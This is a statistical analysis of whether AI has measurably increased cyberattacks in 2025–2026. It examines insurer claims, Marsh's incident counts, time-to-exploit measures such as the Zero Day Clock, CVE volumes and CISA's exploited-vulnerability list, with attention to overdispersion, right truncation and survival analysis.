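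Allianz Commercial (2025) found the opposite pattern in the first half of 2025. It had around 300 claims, about as many as a year earlier, but overall severity fell by more than half and large claims became about 30% less frequent. Heavy tails make such differences between insurers likely, because a few large losses account for most of the money lost, as in AXA XL's claims, and each insurer has different large losses.

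| Insurer and clients | Periods compared | Change in claim frequency | Change in average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience, all clients | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Up 36% | Down 40% |
| Travelers, fraud and email compromise | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Up 57% | Up about 30% since 2023 |
| Chubb, large US firms | 2024 to 2025 | Down 34% | Up 100% |
| Chubb, mid-sized US firms | 2024 to 2025 | Down 13% | Up 22% |
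| At-Bay, all clients | Latest annual comparison | Up 7% | Record high of $221,000 |
| Allianz Commercial, all clients | First half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | About the same number of claims | Down more than 50% |

A strong, general effect of AI should have moved most of these figures in the same direction, but they disagree. AI could still have had a smaller effect, or one limited to fraud. The figures also don't cover the second half of 2026. In a forecast that November, Coalition warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill 2026, *Coalition*).

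### Marsh's count for October 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Marsh, a large insurance broker. Its clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026).

If incidents are independent, the variance of the difference between two counts is about the sum of the counts. The standard error is then √(105 + 48), or 12.4, and the gap of 57 incidents is

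57 / 12.4 = 4.6 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The square-root test gives almost the same answer, 4.7.

Shared causes make the result much weaker. If the counts have an overdispersion factor of 5, the standard error grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the gap shrinks to about 2.1 standard errors. That is barely above the 1.96 needed for significance, and if overdispersion were above about 5.5, the gap would not be significant. With an overdispersion factor of 5 and a baseline of 48, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 170% or more.

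Nobody has published the factor for Marsh's fortnightly counts, but its yearly counts vary a lot. Notifications from clients in the United States and Canada fell by 29% in 2025, as Lerner (2026) reports in *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*. Marsh attributed this mainly to 2025 having no event like the Change Healthcare attack or the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers worldwide in 2024 (Marathe, 2026, *Marsh*). The May 2026 rate, extended over a year, gives about 1,250 incidents. If these clients reported that many in 2025, the fall would be about nine times the standard error for independent incidents. A factor of 5 is therefore not a pessimistic assumption for a period that includes a mass event.

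Some of the late October incidents may have shared a cause. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that European governments took websites offline on October 21 after researchers used AI to find old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It does not report whether attackers used the flaws against Marsh's clients. If about 37 of the 105 incidents had a single cause, counting them as one event would be enough to make the gap non-significant. A list of the incidents with their causes would show whether that many did.

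AI could still be responsible for incidents that share a cause. If attackers used AI to find one flaw and exploited it against 40 firms, AI would have caused all 40 incidents. But those incidents would be evidence of one damaging event, not of a lasting rise in the rate of attacks.

Marsh compared two of the 12 fortnights between mid-May and the end of October without explaining the choice in its report. Even if the rate never changed, the busiest and quietest of 12 fortnights would differ by about 2.3 standard errors on average. Marsh's gap is slightly smaller than that with fivefold overdispersion, but much larger if incidents were independent. The simplest remedy would be to publish all 12 counts, ideally with those for the same fortnights in 2025.

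Seasonality could explain part of the rise. In Marsh's *UK Cyber Claims 2025*, the third and fourth quarters were the busiest, so October might exceed May in an ordinary year. The UK total of 668 notifications in 2025 was a record, but it was only 8% above 2024. That difference would be about 1.4 standard errors even if the notifications were independent.

Growth in Marsh's business is a less likely explanation, because its number of clients would have had to double in five months. A change in reporting is more plausible, since news of a "Black October" may have led nervous clients to notify Marsh of suspicious events they would have ignored in May.

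Evidence from other companies suggests that at least part of the rise was real. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%. Several compared October with October 2025, which removes seasonal effects. Incidents rose 72% at Kroll and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton, and tripled at Sygnia. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase, and Rapid7 said its total rose 41% while severe incidents stayed level.

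These firms' counts are not independent either. Some firms had to turn victims away, and a victim that calls three firms can appear in three counts. None of the published counts is adjusted for growth in the firms' customer numbers. Still, an increase at so many firms is hard to explain as chance variation in Marsh's two fortnights. It is more likely than not that attacks increased in October, but the data do not show how large the increase was or whether it will last.

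Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, told Reuters there were signs that attackers were using AI tools and agents to find vulnerabilities, and that AI could account for a significant number of the incidents. She named the speed and scale of AI adoption as a main factor, along with the longer time organisations were taking to contain attacks. In this account, AI lets attackers find unpatched software and weak passwords faster and attack more targets with fewer people.

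This explanation is plausible, but Schnur did not say in how many incidents investigators had found AI. Slower containment is also a different cause from better attacks. If response firms were short of staff in October, incidents that victims would normally have stopped early could have become serious enough to report.

### Why few claims mention AI

Insurers usually classify a claim by what happened, not by the tools the criminal used. The categories in NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, which covers 10,402 claims, include ransomware, business email compromise, wire transfer fraud, phishing and staff mistakes, but not AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, the claim goes under phishing.

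A case from Resilience shows that AI can clearly help attackers without adding to loss totals. The finance chief of a small financial firm joined an audio call in which attackers used cloned voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer to request an urgent payment. The firm wired the money, but Resilience helped recover all of it, so the loss from the stolen payment was zero.

According to the press release for Allianz Commercial's November 2026 report, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers on current claims data (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026). Allianz considers confirmed AI-related losses only a small part of the total, because AI's role is often hard to identify and insurers may file the losses under cyber, crime, product liability or directors' liability.

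The report divides AI losses into four types:

- Direct losses, where an AI system itself makes a harmful mistake.
- Related losses, where AI is a material factor in a wider legal or business problem, such as a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI.
- Accelerated losses, where AI helps with a cyberattack or fraud.
- Dependency losses, where a firm's reliance on AI makes an outage longer or more expensive.

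Only the accelerated losses could show offensive uplift. The press release's examples of large AI claims are of other types, namely accidents blamed on vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders. Total "AI claims" could therefore rise quickly without any change in cyberattacks.

According to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026), Hinton's account of the report, most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims. Staff often use AI tools without permission or documentation, which makes AI's role in an accident hard to trace. Attackers have even less reason to leave a record. In Allianz's *AI Risk*, Michael Daum, who heads its centre for AI claims, says that AI was probably involved in many cases where nobody can prove it. He may well be right, but without evidence we can't tell how many such cases there are.

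Policy wording gives most insurers little reason to check whether AI contributed to a loss. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND studied insurers' filings with American regulators for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group has policies that don't mention AI. RAND identified this last group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the wording of the exclusions.

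If a policy doesn't mention AI, an ordinary ransomware claim may be payable whether or not the attackers used an AI model, so the adjuster doesn't need to find out. RAND also describes AI as a multiplier of existing attacks rather than a source of new kinds, so the old claim categories still fit.

New policy terms could change what claims say and which losses are labeled as AI losses. In March 2024, the insurer Coalition added wording that covers security failures involving AI and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes, which gives victims a reason to mention AI. Berkley, another insurer, has filed a very broad AI exclusion for some specialty policies, which would give clients with those policies a reason to leave AI out of their claims. The same attack could therefore count as an AI loss at one insurer but not at another.

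Allianz is developing a system that would code AI claims by cause across all types of insurance. The system should eventually make claims data more useful, but the first years of data will be misleading. Suppose AI plays a part in 200 of an insurer's claims every year, and adjusters recognise 10 of them before the new system and 100 after it. Recorded AI claims would rise tenfold while attackers' use of AI stayed the same. To avoid this, the insurer would have to apply the new rules to a sample of old claims, and many of those files won't contain the needed evidence.

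## Does the shrinking time to exploitation measure AI?

Insurers' files rarely record whether attackers used AI, but lists of exploited vulnerabilities contain dates, which can show whether attackers have become faster. The usual measure is time to exploit, which runs from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation. The best-known average fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. Most of that fall happened before AI agents could do much for attackers, and part of it is probably due to how researchers collect and group the dates.

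AI can speed up individual attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign from late August 2026 in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management server. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim less than four hours after they started. The campaign compromised 395 organisations. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". These cases don't show how much faster the typical attack has become.

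### Which dates count

Time to exploit is the time between a start date and an end date, and each can be defined in several ways. The start can be the day someone first described the flaw publicly, the day its CVE entry appeared, or the day the patch came out. The end can be the day someone published exploit code, the day of the first known attack, or the day an organisation such as CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

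Suppose someone describes a flaw on a mailing list on day 0. Exploit code appears on day 3, the first attack comes on day 5, the CVE entry on day 8, the patch on day 10 and the CISA listing on day 14. The flaw's time to exploit can be measured in nine ways, starting from the mailing list post, the CVE entry or the patch and ending at the exploit code, the first attack or the CISA listing.

| Days from | To exploit code | To first attack | To CISA listing |
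|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| CVE publication | −5 | −3 | 6 |
| Patch | −7 | −5 | 4 |

For example, according to Ezra and Zhang, attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026 on Amazon's decoy servers four days before disclosure but only 12 hours before the fix.

Changing the start date can alter the average time to exploitation more than several years of real change. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant, a security company that Google now owns. On average, the patch came about nine days after disclosure. Measuring from the patch instead of disclosure would therefore lower the average by about nine days, more than the drop from 2024 to 2025 in Mandiant's series.

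The end dates aren't interchangeable either. In the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, 3.7% of the vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020 had recorded attacks and 6.5% had public exploit code, but only 1.3% had both. A study that used the release of exploit code as its end date would therefore miss about two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of exploit code and the timing of attacks.

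The recorded date of the first attack on a vulnerability is the date when somebody first noticed one. For 17% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the Cyentia data, sensors recorded an attack on the first day they had a signature for recognising it. Attacks on some of those vulnerabilities had probably started earlier. Better sensors would make the recorded dates earlier even if attackers did nothing differently.

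The choice of average also affects the result. If five flaws have delays of −30, 0, 0, 2 and 900 days, the mean is 174 days and the median is 0. A trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest values is 0.7 days.

### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant reports the mean time from the patch to the first known exploitation. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. The mean then fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and to five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

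By 2023 the mean time to exploitation had already fallen by 58 days, 83% of the total 70-day fall. AI agents could do little hacking on their own at that time. Mandiant doesn't attribute the rest of the fall to AI either. *M-Trends 2026*, its annual report (Kutscher, 2026), says that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

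Much of the earlier fall came from a change in the mix of vulnerabilities. Mandiant calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, zero-days rose from 61–62% of exploited vulnerabilities in earlier years to 70% in 2023. Suppose attackers exploit the average zero-day 20 days before its patch and the average other flaw 60 days after. Raising the share of zero-days from 62% to 70% would then cut the mean time to exploitation from about 10 days to 4, even if attackers exploited each type no faster than before. The magazine also notes that companies have become better at detecting zero-days, so earlier studies may have missed many of them.

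AI should help attackers most directly after a patch, when they can study the fix to find the flaw. Mandiant's studies show no clear acceleration in the first weeks. In the study by Metrick and colleagues, attackers first exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities, or about 25, after the patch. They exploited at least 29% of these within a week of the patch and 64% within a month. In 2023, the shares were 29% and 56%, based on 41 vulnerabilities. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate change, but the four-day delay in the print-server campaign would not have been unusual in either period.

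Very long delays did become rarer. In earlier years attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of patched flaws, but in 2023 they took that long for only two flaws. Some of this difference comes from which vulnerabilities each study included. The first study included old flaws first seen exploited in 2019, including one with a CVE number from 2010 and one from 2012. The later study included only flaws disclosed in 2023 and came out in October 2024, so it couldn't contain a delay of more than 22 months. A single delay of nine years adds 55 days to the mean delay across 60 vulnerabilities.

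A negative mean is also a poor measure of attackers' speed. For a zero-day, the delay depends on how long attackers use the flaw before the software maker finds out and releases a fix. If defenders used AI to discover such attacks after 10 days instead of 100, the mean would rise towards zero, and attackers would seem to have slowed down.

### Exploited by the day of publication

VulnCheck measures the time from a vulnerability's CVE publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. In 2024, 23.6% of newly exploited vulnerabilities had such evidence on or before the day of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share rose to about 29% in 2025, but describes the timing in the two years as highly consistent. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. If AI were steadily making early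 exploitation more common, the share should have kept rising.

These early cases are not all zero-days. Garrity told *Infosecurity Magazine* that some vulnerabilities appeared in public advisories first, then came under attack, and only later received a CVE entry (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*). VulnCheck published the CVE entries for 81 of the 884 vulnerabilities newly exploited in 2025. If it did so because it had seen attacks, exploitation necessarily came before the CVE entry. This could account for at most 9 of the 29 percentage points, while the rise from 2024 was only about 5 points.

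Exploitation before publication was also common long before AI agents. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), a study of campaigns by advanced, often state-linked hacking groups, reports that roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities were first exploited before publication. Such groups are unusually skilled, so their share isn't a baseline for all attackers.

The security company Rapid7 uses a later end date, the day CISA adds the vulnerability to its list. Its *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) reports that the median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Faster attacks would shorten this delay, but so would faster listing by CISA. According to TechTarget, Rapid7 had found a median of one day in 2022, but that was the time from disclosure to known exploitation in a different set of vulnerabilities. The higher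 medians in 2024 and 2025 therefore don't show that attackers became slower.

### The Zero Day Clock

The most dramatic figures come from the website Zero Day Clock. Many well-known security experts, including Schneier, support its call for action. Its methods page, *The Signatories*, describes a dataset of more than 3,500 vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of all those published since 2018.

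The start date is publication in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's version of the CVE catalogue. The end date is the first sign of exploitation, which comes from VulnCheck's list in 74% of cases and CISA's in 7%. For the other 19%, mostly from before 2022, the project uses the date of public exploit code. It drops delays below −180 days and groups vulnerabilities by the year in their CVE number. These are the results in Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*:

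| CVE year | Median delay in days | Trimmed mean in days | Exploited by day of publication | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
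| 2026 (to May) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

The most detailed criticism is jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock*. Its author likes the idea of the project but thinks the chart mostly shows skewed data. The author works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objections are specific enough to check.

One objection is that the Zero Day Clock mixed two definitions. Its main page measured the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, while another page measured the time from public disclosure to an available exploit. An early version did count demonstration code on GitHub as an exploit. The current method requires confirmed exploitation for every vulnerability, which answers most of this objection. The remaining use of exploit-code dates probably shortens the early delays, so it can't explain why they are so long.

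Another objection is that hardly anyone systematically tracked exploitation in 2018. CISA's list began in November 2021, and VulnCheck was founded that year. If attackers exploited a flaw immediately in July 2018 but the earliest record of exploitation is the flaw's entry in CISA's list, attackers will appear to have taken more than three years to exploit it.

The Clock's medians support this objection. A flaw published in mid-2018 with the median delay of 771 days would show its first sign of exploitation in August 2020. The same calculation gives October 2020 for flaws from 2019 and February 2021 for flaws from 2020, so the typical dates for all three years fall within about six months of each other. Attackers may have taken up many old flaws at that time, but more likely the records became good enough then to show exploitation. When the first evidence for several years' flaws arrives at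 about the same time, each later year automatically has a shorter delay.

The blog also objects to starting the Clock at the CVE entry, which can appear as much as ten years after the flaw became public. If attacks begin after disclosure but before the CVE entry, the Clock counts the flaw as a zero-day. At the time of the blog's comparison, the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB listed 89. Part of the gap comes from the Clock's broader definition, which includes every flaw with evidence of exploitation on the day of publication.

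The reproducibility guide comes closest to a reply. It lists the public sources and rules so that outsiders can repeat the calculation, and reports that an "independent agent" passed every check on May 11, 2026, confirming that the medians, means and zero-day shares matched the expected values. This is useful evidence against arithmetic mistakes, but the agent checked only whether the project had followed its own rules, not whether exploitation records from 2018 are comparable with those from 2025.

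The project's prediction model fits the data closely, which served as another check. The original model assumed the delay shrinks exponentially, and the blog mentions a forecast of one minute by 2028. A close fit doesn't make the forecast reliable, because a curve can fit a trend in record-keeping just as well as a trend in attacks.

### Recent delays always look short

For 2025 alone, the published figures range from −7 to 120 days.

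| Source | Measured from | Measured to | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | First sign of exploitation | Median of 0, trimmed mean of 21 |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median of 5, mean of 28.5 |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 |

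The Clock and VulnCheck reach contrasting results even though they use similar start and end dates, and the Clock takes most of its end dates from VulnCheck. They differ mainly in how they group vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's 2025 figure covers flaws of any age that attackers were first known to exploit that year, and 320 of the 884 had been public for more than a year. The Clock's figure covers flaws with a 2025 CVE number, and none of these could have a delay longer than about 16 months by the audit in May 2026.

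Statisticians call this bias right truncation. Recent vulnerabilities can have only short delays in the data, because those that attackers will exploit later are not yet included.

Suppose attackers eventually exploit every vulnerability in a group, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 365 days that never changes. If researchers watch for T days and average only the delays they have seen, the expected result is

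average seen = 365 − T / (e^(T/365) − 1)

For five years, T is 1,825 and the result is about 353 days. For 180 days, it is about 83.

| Of 1,000 vulnerabilities | Watched for five years | Watched for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited so far | 993 | 389 |
| Mean delay among these | 353 days | 83 days |
| Median delay among these | 251 days | 79 days |

A chart comparing these two groups would show the delay falling by more than three-quarters, even though attackers' speed hasn't changed. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't fix this, because both are calculated without the late cases.

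The Cyentia Institute encountered the same problem in real data. In one edition of its research, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch than when it appeared afterwards. With a longer history of vulnerabilities, the difference grew to 98 days. The institute warned readers not to take either number too seriously, because the average would keep growing as the period got longer.

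Truncation doesn't explain the whole fall in the Clock's figures. If delays followed an exponential distribution with a constant mean of 365 days, the mean observed by May 2026 would be about 240 days for flaws from 2024 and about 140 for flaws from 2025. The Clock's trimmed means are much lower, at 53 and 21 days. Real delays don't follow an exponential distribution, so this comparison is only approximate. Better detection and faster attacks could both have contributed to the fall.

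Truncation also inflates the Clock's share of zero-days. The share rose from 48% for 2024 to 54% for 2025, even though the number of zero-days fell from about 298 to 261. It rose only because the number of later exploitations fell even more, from about 322 to 222, and the 2025 group had one less year to accumulate them. If 2025 eventually reaches 322 later exploitations too, its share of zero-days will fall to about 45%.

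The project lists among its limitations that this bias lowers recent values. The effect is strongest for 2026, which has only 44 vulnerabilities and at most a few months of observation.

Grouping vulnerabilities by the date of exploitation, as VulnCheck does, avoids right truncation, but the average delay then falls when the number of published vulnerabilities grows, because a larger share of those available to attackers are new. If publications grow by 20% a year and the average delay stays at 365 days for flaws published in every year, the mean among flaws exploited in a given year is 309 days.

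This may be why VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, when CVE publications rose sharply. The share exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of the total to 30%.

### Following every vulnerability for the same time

The simplest remedy is to give every vulnerability the same follow-up period. An analyst could count how many vulnerabilities attackers exploited within 180 days of publication, leaving out any published less than 180 days ago. In the example above, the count would be 389 out of 1,000 for both old and new vulnerabilities, which correctly shows no change. The analyst must then wait six months for the result. A 30-day window gives an answer sooner but can't show changes in exploitation after day 30.

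VulnCheck made this kind of comparison by counting vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication. It found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. This is the best available evidence against a large acceleration up to June 2026, though Google's September 2026 study reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. With a baseline of about 195, the square-root test would reliably detect a rise of 30% if the cases were independent, or 60% with an overdispersion factor of 3.5. It could easily miss a smaller rise. The 2026 count may also grow as more evidence arrives, and it excludes the print-server campaign and the PHP attacks, which came later.

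Survival analysis uses data on vulnerabilities that researchers have watched for different lengths of time. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. Here, the event being timed is exploitation instead of death, and vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet are included for as long as researchers have watched them.

In the example with 180 days of observation, the 389 exploited flaws contribute an average of 83 days each and the other 611 contribute 180 days each, for a total of about 142,000 days. Dividing that total by the 389 exploitations gives 365 days, the correct average time to exploitation, even though observation lasted only 180 days.

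That shortcut works only if the delay is exponential. The more general Kaplan–Meier method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses it to study how long flaws in the Linux operating system remain unfixed. For exploitation, the estimated share still unexploited after t days is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

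with one factor for each day up to t on which attackers first exploited at least one flaw. On each such day, d is the number newly exploited and n is the number that were still unexploited and under observation just before.

Suppose researchers follow 100 vulnerabilities, and attackers exploit 10 of them on day 30. Another 40 are so new that their follow-up ends on day 60. Of the remaining 50, attackers exploit five on day 120. The estimated share still unexploited after day 120 is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50), or 81%, so the estimated share exploited by then is 19%. Dividing the 15 exploited vulnerabilities by 100 would give 15%, because it would treat the 40 newest ones as unexploited through day 120.

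Since attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, a survival analysis of all CVEs usually has no median time to exploit. The share exploited within a week, a month or a year is a more useful measure. Counting zero-days as exploited at time zero keeps them in the data and prevents very negative values from dominating an average.

Researchers have already applied this method to the period before capable AI agents. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities, using Kaplan–Meier estimates for exploits published between 2013 and 2020. It measured the time until exploit code was published, so its results could be a baseline for how quickly people write exploits, but not for how quickly criminals use them.

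Neither remedy can recover attacks that nobody recorded in 2018. For years that early, an analyst would have to use only sources that were already collecting data, such as a fixed set of sensors, and count only the time after each source began collecting.

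## Are more vulnerabilities being exploited, or only more being found?

Attackers could also gain from AI by exploiting more vulnerabilities, even if each one took them as long as before. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, but AI helps defenders find flaws too, so this alone is not evidence of more attacks. Until July 2026, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities grew only slightly faster than in 2025. From August to late November, it grew about twice as fast as in the same months of 2025.

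*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13 and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

### Why CVE counts can rise without more attacks

A CVE entry shows that someone found and reported a flaw, not that anyone exploited it. If a software maker uses an AI model to find a flaw, fixes it and publishes an entry, the CVE count rises by one even if no attacker ever exploits it.

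Microsoft's monthly security releases averaged about 100 advisories before June 2026, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an article for Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos. The September release had 975 and the October release had 1,415. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The October count is from release day, so it excludes any later attacks.

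Talos attributes the surge to AI models working through decades of old code in widely used software. The models find familiar types of flaws more efficiently but have not found a new type. Dontje expects the numbers to fall once the backlog is gone, and compares the surge to that in format string flaws, a type of programming mistake. Researchers recognised these flaws in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a better model may find flaws in old code that earlier models missed.

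Nobody can count AI-discovered flaws directly, because CVE records have no standard field for them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck more cautiously called the increase consistent with wider use of AI but not entirely attributable to it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-known programme, gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software. It had reported more than 23,000 findings by midyear, but by November 9 VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total.

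Changes in cataloguing also inflate the count. GitHub and VulnCheck have both expanded their cataloguing and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). If one of them publishes an entry this year for a flaw fixed in 2019, this year's count rises. The count also depends on how much work the cataloguers can handle, and dips often occur because people are on holiday or ill.

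### FIRST's forecast

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of CVEs each year. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that the February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In June, FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000.

The updated forecast of 66,000 is 11% above the original 59,427. News coverage often put the increase at 46%, but that figure refers to the count through April, which was 6,420 higher than expected, according to SecurityBrief US. Adding 6,420 to the original forecast gives 65,847, so the update seems to have assumed that the rest of the year would match the original forecast. Instead, the count passed 100,000 in November, about 50% above the update but still within February's very wide interval.

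FIRST also argued that the increase in disclosures did not mean more danger. It distinguished the few flaws that need urgent action from the rest. The urgent ones included flaws on CISA's list and flaws with a score above 10% in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of urgent flaws stayed largely flat while total CVEs rose sharply.

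This was a fair description of the spring, but EPSS scores predict exploitation rather than record it. They also overlap with CISA's list. At midyear, Talos found 32 CVEs with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 and an EPSS score of at least 50%, and 25 of them were already on CISA's list. A flat count of high EPSS scores therefore adds little independent evidence. FIRST's update also came before CISA's list began to grow quickly.

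### CISA's list in 2026

Cisco Talos (2026) compared additions to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities with the year before. It found them roughly level in the first quarter and noted a small spike in April. By the end of June, additions were up 13% and CVEs 49%. By the end of September, additions were up 37% and CVEs 105%, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026).

*CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a later count by the technology site KBY Technologies, gives monthly figures. It lists 324 additions from January 1 to November 27, 2026, against 224 in the same period of 2025. The growth rates in the table differ slightly from Talos's, perhaps because the cut-off dates differ.

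The last two columns use the square-root test from earlier, with 80% power. The monthly additions from January to October 2025 had a mean of 21.4 and a variance of 46, which gives an overdispersion factor of about 2.1. Ten months are too few to measure this factor precisely.

| Additions from January 1 to | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Detectable rise if independent | Detectable rise if overdispersed |
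|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 73 | 71 | −3% | 52% | 79% |
| June 30 | 132 | 146 | +11% | 37% | 57% |
| September 30 | 183 | 246 | +34% | 31% | 47% |
| November 27 | 224 | 324 | +45% | 28% | 42% |

The midyear data were too limited to show whether attackers were exploiting more flaws. The gap between 132 and 146 is only 0.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. But with the measured overdispersion, the test would also have missed a real 30% rise about two times in three, so the data available in July did not justify concluding that AI had made no difference.

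By November 27 the gap had grown to 4.3 standard errors if additions are independent, or 2.9 after allowing for overdispersion. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Most of the increase came after July. CISA added 172 flaws from January to July, compared with 152 a year earlier, and 152 from August to November 27, compared with 72. Comparing only the later months exaggerates the evidence, because nobody chose August as the starting point in advance. April is a more defensible choice, since Anthropic announced Project Glasswing that month and warned that AI-assisted discovery could help attackers. CISA added 253 flaws from April onwards, compared with 151 in the same period a year earlier. That is an increase of 68%, or 3.5 standard errors after allowing for overdispersion.

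The low numbers in late 2025 also make the recent rise look steeper. If CISA had kept adding flaws at its January to July 2025 pace, it would have added about 85 from August to November 27 instead of 72, and the rise to 152 would have been 78% instead of 111%.

CISA's list was already growing before 2026. Rosendahl reports a 30% increase from 2024 to 2025. Another 30% increase would have brought the 2026 count to about 291 by November 27. The actual count of 324 is only 11% higher, a difference chance could easily produce. But one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and steady growth would not explain why additions rose only 13% through July and then doubled.

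### Vendors and listing policy

CISA often adds flaws in one vendor's products to the list together. Cisco had 22 additions by November 27, up from seven a year earlier, and five of the 22 were in one network management product. CISA added ten flaws on November 25, nearly a quarter of that month's total. Such clusters add to the overdispersion.

Clusters can't explain most of the increase, though. Without Cisco, additions still rose from 217 to 302, or 39%. The number of vendors with at least one listed flaw rose from 92 to 123. KBY Technologies interprets this as attackers targeting a wider range of products, but a longer list of flaws would normally include more vendors anyway.

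KBY Technologies also found that newer flaws made up more of the list, since the share with CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% to 13%. That comparison is misleading because a flaw from 2023 was about two years old in 2025 and three in 2026, so the share would probably have fallen even if attackers' preferences had stayed the same.

CISA marks vulnerabilities that it knows criminals have used in ransomware campaigns. It has marked 28 of the 2026 additions to its list and 29 of those from the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure could still grow, because CISA may learn of ransomware use only after listing a vulnerability. So far, the list doesn't show ransomware groups using more vulnerabilities, even though total additions rose by 100.

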